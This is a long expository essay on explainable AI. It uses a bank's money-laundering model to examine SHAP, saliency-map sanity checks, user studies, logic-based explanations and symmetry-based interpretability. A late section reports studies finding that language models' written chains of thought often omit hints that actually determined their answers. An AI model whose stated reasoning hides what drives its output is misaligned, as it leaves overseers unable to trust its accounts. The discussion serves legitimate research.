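Nobody knows how often suppressors make explanations misleading in practice. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors occur widely in real data. In their example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, yet a model needs the patient's age to interpret the reading because normal blood pressure rises with age. However, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes the effect on real explanations as hard to estimate and probably varying by field. Wilming and colleagues note that real suppressors are seldom perfectly unrelated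 to the target, and that their own analysis covers only a linear model. That analysis still proves that the error can happen even in a very simple case, which is enough to refute the assumption that an important feature must be informative.

The statistical association property also has a weakness, because it applies to features one at a time. Suppose half of the bank's customers are bakers and half are jewellers, and half of the invoices in each group are for ovens and half for gold. Only payments that don't match the customer's trade are laundering. Neither the trade nor the invoice alone is associated with laundering, but together they identify every case. A method with the property would have to give both features a score of zero, even though a model could not detect the laundering without both. This is awkward because Haufe and colleagues want XAI to help discover unknown interactions,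 for instance between genes.

### Faithful to the model but silent about the world

Defenders of SHAP can reply that the bar for the weekly average is correct. The model does use that feature, and SHAP is meant to describe the model. If the bank's data scientists want to know which columns they could delete without making the model worse, the bar gives them the right answer and the Pattern method's zero would mislead them.

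Haufe and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish three people with different questions. A developer wants to find the features a model uses, a regulator wants to know whether a protected attribute such as sex unduly affects decisions, and a doctor wants to be sure that the model doesn't depend on something biologically irrelevant. They conclude that no single explanation can answer all three questions. The error is to infer that a feature is a sign of laundering because the model uses it, and few explanations include a warning against this inference.

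Even the phrase "the model uses this feature" is ambiguous. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, X₁ = Y − X₂, so a model that adds the two features recovers Y exactly. If X₂ changes in the real world, X₁ changes in the opposite direction and the output stays the same, but editing only the X₂ column changes the output. Similarly, when Christmas comes, the baker's own deposits rise with the weekly average, and the score may not change. SHAP's usual procedure combines feature values as if they were independent, so it is closer to editing one column than to a real change such as Christmas.

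The ambiguity matters when an auditor looks for discrimination. Suppose recent immigrants send more money abroad for ordinary family reasons, and the bank's model uses nationality to correct for this. The SHAP chart shows a long bar for nationality. The model may be treating nationality as a sign of crime, or it may be using it to keep innocent transfers from looking suspicious. The auditor can't tell which from the bar alone, although the bank might have legal reasons to avoid both uses.

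The same doubt applies to image classifiers. When a heatmap highlights a watermark, developers usually suspect that the model is using it as a shortcut, like the source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in horse photographs. According to *Feature salience* (2026), the model may instead have learned to cancel out the watermark as a nuisance, and may do just as well on images without one. Developers can't tell these cases apart using attribution methods alone. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified the shortcut by also testing what happened when they removed the tag and when they pasted it onto a car.

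Several researchers are trying to add the missing information to the methods. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring a feature's importance requires knowing which features causally influence which. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests a simpler remedy, removing the correlations between features before training the model. For the bank, the causal approach would require someone to specify that Christmas affects deposits and that laundering doesn't affect Christmas. That is easy here but much harder with hundreds of features.

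### Saliency maps that hardly changed when the model did

A method can also fail at the more modest task of describing the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, or heatmaps, for this failure in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. At the time, researchers often judged these maps by how convincing they looked.

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues erased what the network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. They computed a new map at each stage. A map that depends on the model should change a great deal, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random.

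In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Once the top layers were random, its signed scores no longer correlated with the original ones, but a person could still make out the bird in the map. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using any model or training data. Visual inspection is a poor test because an outline of the right object looks like a good explanation.

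Schwalbe and Finzel's table puts plain backpropagation, which passed these tests, in the same row as guided backpropagation, which failed them.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images and the task. In tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, produced visibly different maps for a random network, and passed the check. The method's original failure may therefore have come partly from using pictures with one main object, whose edges stand out whatever the model has learned.

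Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, add that even an untrained network contains some information. A random image network with only its final layer trained can reach 4% accuracy on a task with 1,000 classes, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A map of a random network may therefore be somewhat informative. They treat passing the tests as a necessary condition, because a method that ignores the model altogether is unusable, but a pass proves little. Plain gradients, for example, pass both tests and still give weight to suppressors.

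### Food pictures and proxy tasks

Buçinca and colleagues found a different fault, in how researchers test explanations on people. Many studies use a proxy task, in which participants predict what the AI will decide instead of making the decision themselves.

The participants saw 24 pictures of meals. For each one, a simulated AI judged whether the fat content exceeded a certain percentage, and it was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Both could expose a mistake, such as when the AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

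In the proxy task, 183 participants were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar meals. In a second experiment, other participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and they preferred and trusted explanations that listed ingredients. Yet they noticed the AI's errors more often when they saw similar meals. The proxy task therefore failed to predict which explanations people would prefer in the real task, and those preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped people notice errors.

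Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. A person who has to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, while a person deciding about a meal can ignore it. The prediction tests that could show whether the bank's analysts understand the model are proxy tasks of this kind. They can show what an analyst is able to work out, but not whether the analyst will do so when reviewing the 300th flag of the day.

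Researchers have since run many experiments on joint decisions, but prediction tasks remain in use. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a later study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, that trained people with or without explanations and then compared their accuracy. Some had to predict how a model would tell huskies from wolves, and others had to learn from a model how to classify leaves. GradCAM was among the most useful methods for the husky and wolf task, while integrated gradients was among the most useful for the leaf task.

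Integrated gradients did well with leaves, although its maps keep the outline of an object even when the network is random. That outline may be what a person needs to learn the shape of a leaf, whether or not the model used it. An explanation's usefulness to a reader is therefore weak evidence that it describes the model correctly.

Buçinca and colleagues' results support only part of the objection. They show that popularity and trust are bad measures of an explanation's value, but the researchers propose a more realistic test with people rather than a mathematical one.

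### Three kinds of evaluation

Schwalbe and Finzel took their grouping of metrics from Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose division of evaluation into three kinds is now widely used. Speith and Langer (2023) compare the strengths and weaknesses of each kind in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The bank could use all three.

| Kind of evaluation | Who takes part | Example at the bank | What it leaves open |
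|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Replace the features with the longest bars and measure how far the score moves | Whether the explanation helps anyone |
| Human-grounded | Laypeople with a simplified task | Ask volunteers to predict which payments the model will flag | Whether an investigator would use the explanation at work |
| Application-grounded | The intended users with their real task | Compare analysts' verdicts on settled cases with and without the explanation | Why the explanation helped or failed |

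Functionally grounded tests cost the least and avoid the problems of small or biased participant groups. Application-grounded tests take the most time and money but come closest to measuring what the bank wants to know.

Speith and Langer propose a second way to divide tests, by the stage they examine. An explanation first provides information, which may then produce understanding, which may in turn help to achieve a goal such as fairness or justified trust. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. A perfectly faithful explanation may confuse its reader, and trust may rise merely because the output seems to have a justification. Speith and Langer found no test of the final stage that works without people.

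Formal tests alone are not enough to judge an explanation. As Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) write in *XALIGN*, an explanation can be "faithful to a flawed model, stable yet uninformative". For example, the bank could explain a score by printing every calculation in the network. That explanation would be completely faithful, but no analyst could use it.

Formal tests can also mislead. A common test of faithfulness removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's performance falls. In the two-feature example, removing the suppressor, X₂, raises the model's average squared error by about 0.25, so an explanation that highlights X₂ appears to pass. The test correctly shows that the model depends on X₂, but many researchers treat such a result as proof that the explanation is correct in a broader sense.

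Removing information from an image is harder still. Mucsányi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers blacked out parts of a picture of a flatworm, and the classifier then classified the picture as a crossword puzzle. The black squares had added information. According to Haufe and colleagues, faithfulness metrics also rank the same methods differently, so developers can choose a metric that favours their own method.

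Expert judgement has the opposite weakness. Mucsányi and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, in which people approve an explanation because it shows what they would have looked at themselves. Haufe and colleagues add that an expert may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern that nobody knew about. If the bank's model detected a new laundering technique, an experienced investigator might dismiss its explanation as absurd.

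For real models there is usually no right answer to compare an explanation with, so researchers construct data in which they know the informative features in advance. Haufe and colleagues mention brain scans with artificial lesions and a set of texts for studying gender bias. The bank could add artificial laundering cases and a suppressor, such as the weekly average, to a copy of its data and see which methods mistake the suppressor for a sign of laundering. A method that passes such a test may still fail on real transactions.

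Another option is to show several explanations together. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues developed an interface that displays rules next to importance scores from LIME and two versions of SHAP, so that users can see where the explanations disagree. Three specialists who tried it found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, though the one without a background in XAI had difficulty relating the rules to the scores. Disagreement is a useful warning, but LIME and SHAP could also agree on a misleading answer, because both give weight to suppressors.

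### What survives of the objection

The objection is right that a classification cannot guarantee that an explanation is correct. The label "a local feature attribution for a person in the loop" fits both correct and false explanations. User tests of the kind CERRE recommends don't fully solve this problem, because people can understand, like and even benefit from an explanation that misdescribes the model.

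The objection that the schemes put readability first on principle is weaker. Schwalbe and Finzel provide a place for formal properties but don't record which methods have them. A table listing the tests each method has passed, and the kind of data on which it passed them, would answer much of the criticism.

The critics also need the information that the schemes organise. Haufe and colleagues propose six steps for developing an explanation method: find out what its users need to know, turn those needs into a formal problem, design a method that solves it, analyse the method mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and only then improve qualities such as robustness. The first step is close to CERRE's question about who needs an explanation and why. CERRE then goes on to prototypes and user tests, while Haufe and colleagues first want an exact statement of what would make the explanation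 correct.

The bank should therefore write down what each recipient wants to know before it chooses a method. Some of the questions are about the model and others are about the world, and the two kinds need different checks.

| Recipient | Question | Concerns | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Could we delete this column? | The model | Retrain without it and compare the accuracy |
| Analyst in the loop | Do deposits like these point to laundering? | The world | Compare how common they are in settled laundering cases and in others |
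| Supervisor on the loop | Do the patterns behind the flags still hold? | The world | Repeat that comparison on recent cases |
| Customer | Would three deposits have kept my account open? | The model | Run the model on the changed transfer |
| Auditor | Does the model treat nationality as a sign of crime? | Both | Rerun cases with only the nationality changed, and check how nationality relates to laundering and to the other features |

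A SHAP chart might accompany any of these answers, but it is not enough to check them. The analyst is at particular risk of being misled, because the chart describes the model rather than the customer the analyst is asking about.

Writing the questions down exactly still takes judgement. Someone has to decide whether "points to laundering" means a statistical association, a cause or something else, and mathematics can't show that the choice matches what the analyst meant. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a formalisation can't readily be validated by formal means. They recommend that people from the different disciplines and professions involved develop it together.

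## Formal definitions of explanation and what they leave to the user

Three research programmes have tried to define explanations exactly, and all three leave some choices to people. The first defines an explanation by what it guarantees about a model's output, the second by the formal language that expresses it, and the third by the vocabulary and reasoning capacity of its recipient.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

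Logic-based explanation treats a model as a mathematical function and looks for the features that are enough to fix its output. Suppose the bank uses a small rule with three yes-or-no features: many cash deposits in a week (x₁), a same-day transfer abroad (x₂) and an amount above €8,000 (x₃). The rule flags a transfer if

x₁ and (x₂ or x₃).

All three features hold for the baker's transfer, so its input is (1, 1, 1) and the rule flags it.

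An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. To test a set S, the bank fixes its features at the baker's values and lets the others vary freely. If v is the baker's transfer and f the model, S is sufficient when

for every input x: if x agrees with v on S, then f(x) = f(v).

The set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. The baker's transfer has two abductive explanations, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The deposits (1) and the transfer abroad (2) guarantee a flag whatever the amount (3), and the deposits and the amount guarantee one wherever the money goes. The set {2, 3} is not sufficient, because without the deposits there is no flag.

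A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the output while the other features keep their values. In this example, the sets are {1} and {2, 3}. Changing the deposits can remove the flag, and so can changing both the destination and the amount. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, a contrastive explanation does not specify the new values.

The abductive explanations are the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and the reverse also holds. Such sets are called minimal hitting sets. If the fixed features included none of the features in a contrastive explanation, all of those features would be free to change and the flag could disappear. To share a feature with both of the contrastive explanations {1} and {2, 3}, a set needs feature 1 and either 2 or 3, so the abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. *Towards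 Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) traces this duality to Reiter's work on fault diagnosis in the 1980s. A bank that has found every explanation of one kind can work out the other kind without consulting the model again.

An abductive explanation is an if-then rule without exceptions, and a computer can verify it without user input. It can still be as selective as a counterfactual. The bank could truthfully tell the baker that the deposits and the amount guaranteed the flag, without mentioning the transfer abroad.

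The guarantee also depends on what counts as the same output. For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues treat two scores as the same if they differ by no more than a tolerance δ. Around the baker's original score of 0.91, a tolerance of 0.11 covers almost exactly the scores that lead to a flag. A tolerance of 0.01 requires nearly the same score, so the explanation will usually need more features. "Every input" may also include impossible ones, such as an account older than its owner. Excluding these can shorten an explanation, but someone has to specify which combinations are impossible.

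### The cost of a guarantee

A simple way to find an abductive explanation is to fix every feature and then free them one at a time. After each step, a program searches for a counterexample, meaning an input that agrees with the fixed features but has a different output. If it finds one, it fixes the feature again. For the baker's transfer, freeing x₁ produces a counterexample, freeing x₂ does not, and then freeing x₃ does, which leaves {1, 3}. If the program had tried x₃ before x₂, it would have found {1, 2}.

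This procedure needs only one search per feature, but each search can be very slow. According to Létoffé and colleagues, several families of classifier have polynomial-time algorithms for finding a single explanation, meaning the running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. For other families the problem is computationally hard, so researchers translate the model into logical formulas and use automated solvers. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) write that such reasoning is still a challenge for highly complex models, despite recent progress. The bank could get guaranteed explanations for a decision tree, but probably not for a neural network with a hundred million weights.

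Even a simple model can have more explanations for one decision than a user could read. Suppose a rule flags any transfer with at least ten of twenty warning signs, and one transfer shows all twenty. Any ten of them guarantee the flag, so the transfer has 184,756 abductive explanations. Each is minimal, meaning it has no redundant features, but it still lists ten signs. An analyst with 72 seconds might manage to read one, but would have no reason to prefer it to the others.

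### A SHAP score of zero for the only relevant feature

In this programme, a feature is relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation. Marques-Silva and colleagues use this definition to test whether SHAP gives relevant features some importance and irrelevant ones none. They describe a model with two yes-or-no features for which SHAP fails the test.

In a banking version of their example, x₁ records whether the payee is a verified supplier, x₂ records whether the transfer goes abroad, and the output is a risk rating.

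| Verified supplier (x₁) | Transfer abroad (x₂) | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For example, a transfer abroad to a verified supplier has a rating of 1. The supplier's status guarantees this rating wherever the money goes, so the only abductive explanation is {1}, and the destination is irrelevant.

SHAP instead measures how the expected rating changes as each feature becomes known, averaged over every possible order. The average rating of all four cases is 0.75. Learning the supplier's status first raises the expected rating by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1. Learning it after the destination lowers the expected rating by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1. The supplier's status scores the average of these changes, which is 0. Learning the destination raises the expected rating by 0.5 if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second, so the destination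 scores 0.25. The chart would therefore show a bar for the destination, which is irrelevant, but none for the supplier's status, which is relevant.

Létoffé and colleagues present similar failures for models with continuous inputs and outputs, so the problem is not limited to yes-or-no features. They also quote researchers who defend SHAP by citing its wide use and contribution to discoveries, and reply that popularity does not show that a method is rigorous.

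A better defence of SHAP is that the zero correctly averages two opposite effects, and that the destination does matter when the supplier is unverified. Both scores may be useful to a data scientist who wants to know how features shift the rating from its average, but they would mislead an analyst who wants to know what determined this rating. The example proves that SHAP can fail to answer the analyst's question, but it does not show how often this happens, because the example's designers chose the ratings to produce the failure.

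### Scores based on sufficient sets

Marques-Silva and colleagues keep SHAP's averaging but give each set of features a value of 1 if it is sufficient for the output and 0 otherwise. A feature gets credit each time adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient. The idea comes from the study of voting power, where voters get credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

The three features of the baker's transfer can be added to the set in six orders. The deposits complete a sufficient set in four of them, and the destination and the amount do so in one each. The corrected scores are therefore 0.67 for the deposits and 0.17 each for the destination and the amount. In the supplier example, the supplier's status scores 1 and the destination scores 0. An irrelevant feature always scores 0 because adding it never completes a sufficient set. The method also works for outputs without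 a numerical order, such as "release", "hold" and "report".

The corrected scores still describe only the model. A suppressor such as the shops' weekly average of cash deposits can be logically relevant, because changing it can change the model's output, even though it does not indicate laundering.

No known polynomial-time algorithm computes the corrected scores exactly. The tool nuSHAP estimates them from random orders of the features, and in the experiments it had a 98.5% chance of being within 0.0015 of the exact value. Each order requires several sufficiency checks, which would take too long for a complex model, so nuSHAP checks sufficiency against a sample of inputs. It accepts a set of features as sufficient if no sampled input matches the explained input on those features but has a different output.

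This shortcut is fast but weakens the guarantee. If the bank's sample contains no innocent customer with six cash deposits, the deposits alone will appear to guarantee a flag. The risk grows with the number of features, because a sample then covers a smaller share of the possible combinations. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are accurate for the data but may not fully reflect the model.

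On a laptop, nuSHAP took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds on average to explain one output from ten tabular datasets, which would be fast enough for the bank's analyst. On the eleventh dataset, images of handwritten digits, it took 49 seconds, compared with 281 for SHAP. SHAP was faster on several of the smaller problems.

The researchers also compared how the two tools ranked the five most important features, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1 that gives the top ranks the most weight. The average overlap was 0.84 for the iris flower dataset, but below 0.5 for eight of the eleven datasets and 0.0 for the digits dataset. The three datasets with the highest overlap have only four or six features, so the two top-five lists had to share most of their entries.

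Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's importance scores were misleading in almost all tests. The results support the weaker conclusion that the two tools measure different things. "Misleading" means that a score conflicts with logical relevance, and the experiments had no human participants who could have been misled. The tests also judged relevance from samples, so nuSHAP's own rankings may differ from the model's true ones. The 2026 overview reports the same experiments, so it is not an independent replication.

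### Explanations as sentences in a formal language

Logic-based explanation assumes that the features already mean something to the reader, like "many cash deposits" rather than the brightness of one pixel. The categorical account of explanation, which Barbiero and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't assume this. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that can describe processes by their inputs, outputs and connections. A learning system takes in data and parameters and produces predictions, which an optimiser uses to update the parameters. An explainer also outputs an explanation.

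Barbiero and colleagues define an explanation as a set of sentences in a formal language, or a model of such a set. A model, in the logician's sense, is an interpretation that gives the symbols values and makes the sentences true. Their example of a sentence is "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane". For a bank, a sentence might be "if there are many deposits and a transfer abroad, flag". LIME's bar chart is a model because it gives each feature a concrete degree of relevance. Barbiero and colleagues classify most XAI methods as models.

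The account then defines the familiar types of method by what the explainer receives.

| Type of explainer | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Built-in | Entries from a dataset and its own parameters |
| Post-hoc | The inputs, outputs and parameters of a trained model |
| Model-agnostic | The inputs and outputs of the model it explains, without its parameters |
| Model-specific | The inputs, outputs and parameters of the model it explains |

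These definitions do not include a user, so an engineer could classify a method from the program's inputs alone. They also cover the SHAP values that the bank's second program receives, which Schwalbe and Finzel's definition of explaining does not. The new definitions conflict over LIME, however. Barbiero and colleagues count it as both post-hoc and model-agnostic, but it does not receive the parameters that the post-hoc definition includes. The conflict disappears if an explainer may ignore some of its inputs, but the definitions then distinguish the types less clearly.

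The categorical definition of an explanation is also very permissive, because it specifies the form of an explanation but does not require it to be true or useful. "The transfer goes abroad or it does not" qualifies because it is a sentence in a formal language, but it explains nothing. "If there are no cash deposits, flag" also qualifies, though it is false of the bank's rule. Logic-based explanation would reject both, since neither identifies features that guarantee the baker's flag.

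Barbiero and colleagues left a mathematical definition of "understandability" to future research, but they recommend turning charts and heatmaps into symbolic statements. They argue that explanations tied to a specific context often hinder human understanding in the long run. This is a claim about people, so testing it would require user studies.

### A user with a vocabulary and limited computation

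A later paper, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), includes the user in the formal definition. It considers a model interpretable to a user if the model's output, translated into the user's terms, matches the answer the user works out from the translated input. Suppose the bank's analyst reads the translated details of every possible payment and predicts which ones the model will flag. The model is fully interpretable to that analyst if the predictions are all correct, and partly interpretable if they are correct for only some payments.

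In early 2026, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed four conditions for interpretability in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. The first is that the user can predict the model's outputs. Checking this directly is usually impossible, since even an image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ variants, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. They therefore compressed the input into a much smaller set of concepts that keeps the information needed for the output. They rejected traditional feature attribution because it works with the original inputs and does not guarantee that a suitable compressed set exists. They described the structure of the user's reasoning, such as being able to think only in linear terms, as "assumed to be given".

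In June 2026, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues published a revised theory with three conditions in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They call the conditions symmetries, a term from mathematics and physics for properties that survive a change, as a circle keeps its shape when it turns. The theory treats the user as a parameter that the designer sets. In the version they develop, the user has a vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how strongly each concept applies, and limited time or computing power. This user can be an expert, a group of people or another AI system.

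The first symmetry concerns the meaning of concepts. If the user thinks a change to the input makes a concept apply more strongly, that change must also raise the model's score for the concept. For example, if the analyst considers a bakery more cash-intensive than a software company, the model's score for "cash-intensive" must be higher for the bakery, by any amount.

The second symmetry requires the output to depend only on the shared concepts. If the bank changes the wording of a payment reference but no concept changes, the model's score must stay the same. Otherwise something outside the user's vocabulary is affecting the decision.

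The third symmetry limits how the model may combine concepts. Suppose the analyst can handle only linear formulas, which add up weighted concepts. A function f is linear in this sense if its value at any point c equals the average of its values at equal distances on either side:

f(c) = ½ × (f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)).

A score that rises by 0.1 with each deposit passes this test, because the score at four deposits, 0.4, is the average of the scores at three and five deposits, 0.3 and 0.5. A score based on the square of the number of deposits fails, because 4² is 16 but the average of 3² and 5² is 17. The designer can choose another family of functions for a user who reasons differently.

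Engineers can penalise violations of these symmetries during training or build the symmetries into the model's structure. In small controlled tests, penalties enforced the symmetries only approximately and only on data similar to the training data, while symmetries built into the structure held for all inputs.

Existing models can fail the first symmetry even for a simple concept. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of a handwritten digit image with increasing amounts of red and had three vision-language models rank them. The rankings deviated significantly from the correct order, and two of the models sometimes changed their judgement when the researchers swapped the positions of the two images being compared. One of these two, Moondream2, still had the necessary information in its internal signals. The researchers used those signals to match each image to the most similar of a series of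 reference images, which recovered the correct order. The bank could not repair "cash-intensive" so easily, because there is no measured scale for establishing the correct order.

### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, along with their answer. This text is not a faithful explanation if the answer depends on something else, even though it looks like one. Barbiero and colleagues used the second symmetry to test whether chains of thought are faithful.

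Their measure considers tiny changes to the input's internal representation. Some directions of change affect the output and some affect the concepts, which in this test are the information in the written reasoning. The measure calculates how much of the output's directions the concepts' directions cover:

violation = 1 − ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖² ÷ rank(∇f).

Here the columns of Q_f are perpendicular unit vectors that span the changes affecting the output, the columns of Q_c do the same for the concepts, and rank(∇f) is the number of output directions. Suppose the output responds to changes along (0.6, 0.8) and the only concept responds to changes along (1, 0). The concept covers 0.6² = 0.36 of the output's direction, so the violation is 0.64. The violation ranges from 0, when the concepts fully cover the output directions, to 1, when they cover none of them.

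The written reasoning of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from 2024, consistently had violations above 0.8. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the information behind the next word was largely independent of the information in the reasoning. By contrast, Steerling-8B is a language model that organises its internal signals into concepts, including about 33,000 that it learned with supervision. Its violation fell below 0.1 when they counted the 500 or so most active of these. When they switched off all but 16, the output depended on exactly those 16, but the model's predictions became worse.

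These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The measure considers only very small changes. It does not show what would happen if someone replaced a sentence of the reasoning with a different one.
- Every direction counts equally. A high violation can come from many directions that barely affect the output.
- Words do not change gradually, so the researchers need a continuous substitute for the written reasoning, and the result depends on which one they choose.
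- For Steerling-8B, they measured an internal state close to the final prediction instead of the prediction itself. They also left out about 101,000 concepts that the model had learned without supervision, so the low violation may not describe the complete model.

When K of 16 active concepts count, the formula gives a violation of 1 − K/16, but the reported Steerling-8B curve follows the square root of that value. If the whole curve uses this scale, a violation of 0.1 means that only 1% is uncovered. If the Qwen2.5 figure uses it too, 0.8 means that 64% is uncovered, which is substantial but less than the 80% the formula would imply.

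Other researchers, using different methods, had already found that models' written reasoning is unreliable. Barbiero and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and Barez and colleagues' *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

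The hint experiment is easier to interpret, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer and could check whether the written reasoning included it. It is evidence that written reasoning can leave out a decisive influence. It does not confirm that answers are largely independent of the reasoning, since a model can omit a hint and still use many of the steps it writes down. When a model cannot complete a long calculation without writing intermediate results, its answer must depend on at least some of the text. All of these models are well behind current ones, so the percentages may no longer be typical.

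If the bank uses a language model to write case reports, it can run its own tests of the model's written reasoning. To check whether the reasoning affects the recommendation, the bank could change "six cash deposits" to "three" in the reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether the recommendation changes. To check whether the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the recommendation, the bank could add an irrelevant hint, such as a colleague's guess, and see whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the recommendation follows it.

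### Predictive power from outside the vocabulary

Barbiero and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. They tested this with small language models trained on simple stories, using 623 concepts. They compared the models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word. A model that relied on the concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary language model of similar size.

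Adding a residual, a second channel for information that the concepts miss, closed most of the gap. The best design prevents the residual from influencing the concept-based part during training. Engineers can therefore switch the residual off and recover the model that training on concepts alone would have produced, but doing so returned the perplexity to roughly the concept-only model's level.

Barbiero and colleagues say this design satisfies the second symmetry, but only the concept-based part satisfies it fully. The complete model also uses the residual, so its output can change even when every concept stays the same. Suppose 0.55 of the baker's score of 0.91 comes from concepts and 0.36 from the residual. Without the residual, the score would be far below the threshold of 0.80. The analyst could therefore have a correct explanation of the 0.55 and still not know why the model flagged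 the transfer.

The design shows how much of a score the concepts account for, so the bank could automatically pass transfers with a large residual to an investigator. But most of the improvement in prediction came from information outside the user's vocabulary, so the experiment does not show that the trade-off has disappeared.

### Who chooses the premises

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues argue that once someone has specified the user's vocabulary and limits, mathematics or measurement can determine how far a model satisfies the symmetries, without a user study. They recommend user studies or qualitative research for choosing the vocabulary and limits and for deciding how to display the result, because those choices depend on people.

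This separation answers an important part of the objection that XAI puts readability before correctness. If the bank's analysts like a chart that omits what drives the score, their approval cannot make the model pass the second symmetry. The bank also does not need to repeat a user study each time it retrains the model, as long as its analysts' vocabulary and limits stay the same.

The formal check still requires information from people. For the first symmetry, someone has to collect human judgements to compare with the model's concepts. If two analysts disagree about which businesses are cash-intensive, the same model may be interpretable to one and not the other. The third symmetry requires a realistic limit on the user's reasoning. Barbiero and colleagues admit that 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect easily, and used 16 only as a feasibility check. They did not test whether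 people can work with 16 concepts, or whether analysts find a linear formula easier than a short list of rules.

In the version from early 2026, the first condition was that the user can predict outputs. Barbiero and colleagues no longer count this as one of the symmetries and now treat it as a separate claim that user studies could refute. A model could therefore pass all three formal checks and still confuse its users. Barbiero and colleagues also leave open whether the three symmetries are enough to define interpretability.

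The bank could use a person's position in the loop to help set the premises, and might then test them on the people concerned.

| Recipient | Vocabulary | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in the loop | Deposits, destinations, types of business | A few concepts in 72 seconds |
| Supervisor on the loop | Flags per hour, countries, types of customer | One comparison at a glance, more after an alert |
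| Customer | Events on their own account | No technical knowledge, but weeks to read |
| Auditor | Customer groups, error rates, features | Weeks, with software to help |
| Second program | Numbered features | Computing time per transfer |

If the analysts then fail to predict a model that satisfies every symmetry, the bank has probably misjudged their vocabulary or limits. It can correct the premises and rerun the formal checks. This improves on asking whether analysts like an explanation, because an auditor can see and dispute the premises. People still make judgements under the theory, but they make many of them earlier and state them explicitly.

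Mistakes at that stage can pass every later check. Suppose the bank includes "unusual customer" in the vocabulary, and its analysts tend to apply the term to recent immigrants. The first symmetry requires the model to rank customers as the analysts do, so a model that had learned their prejudice would pass the formal check.
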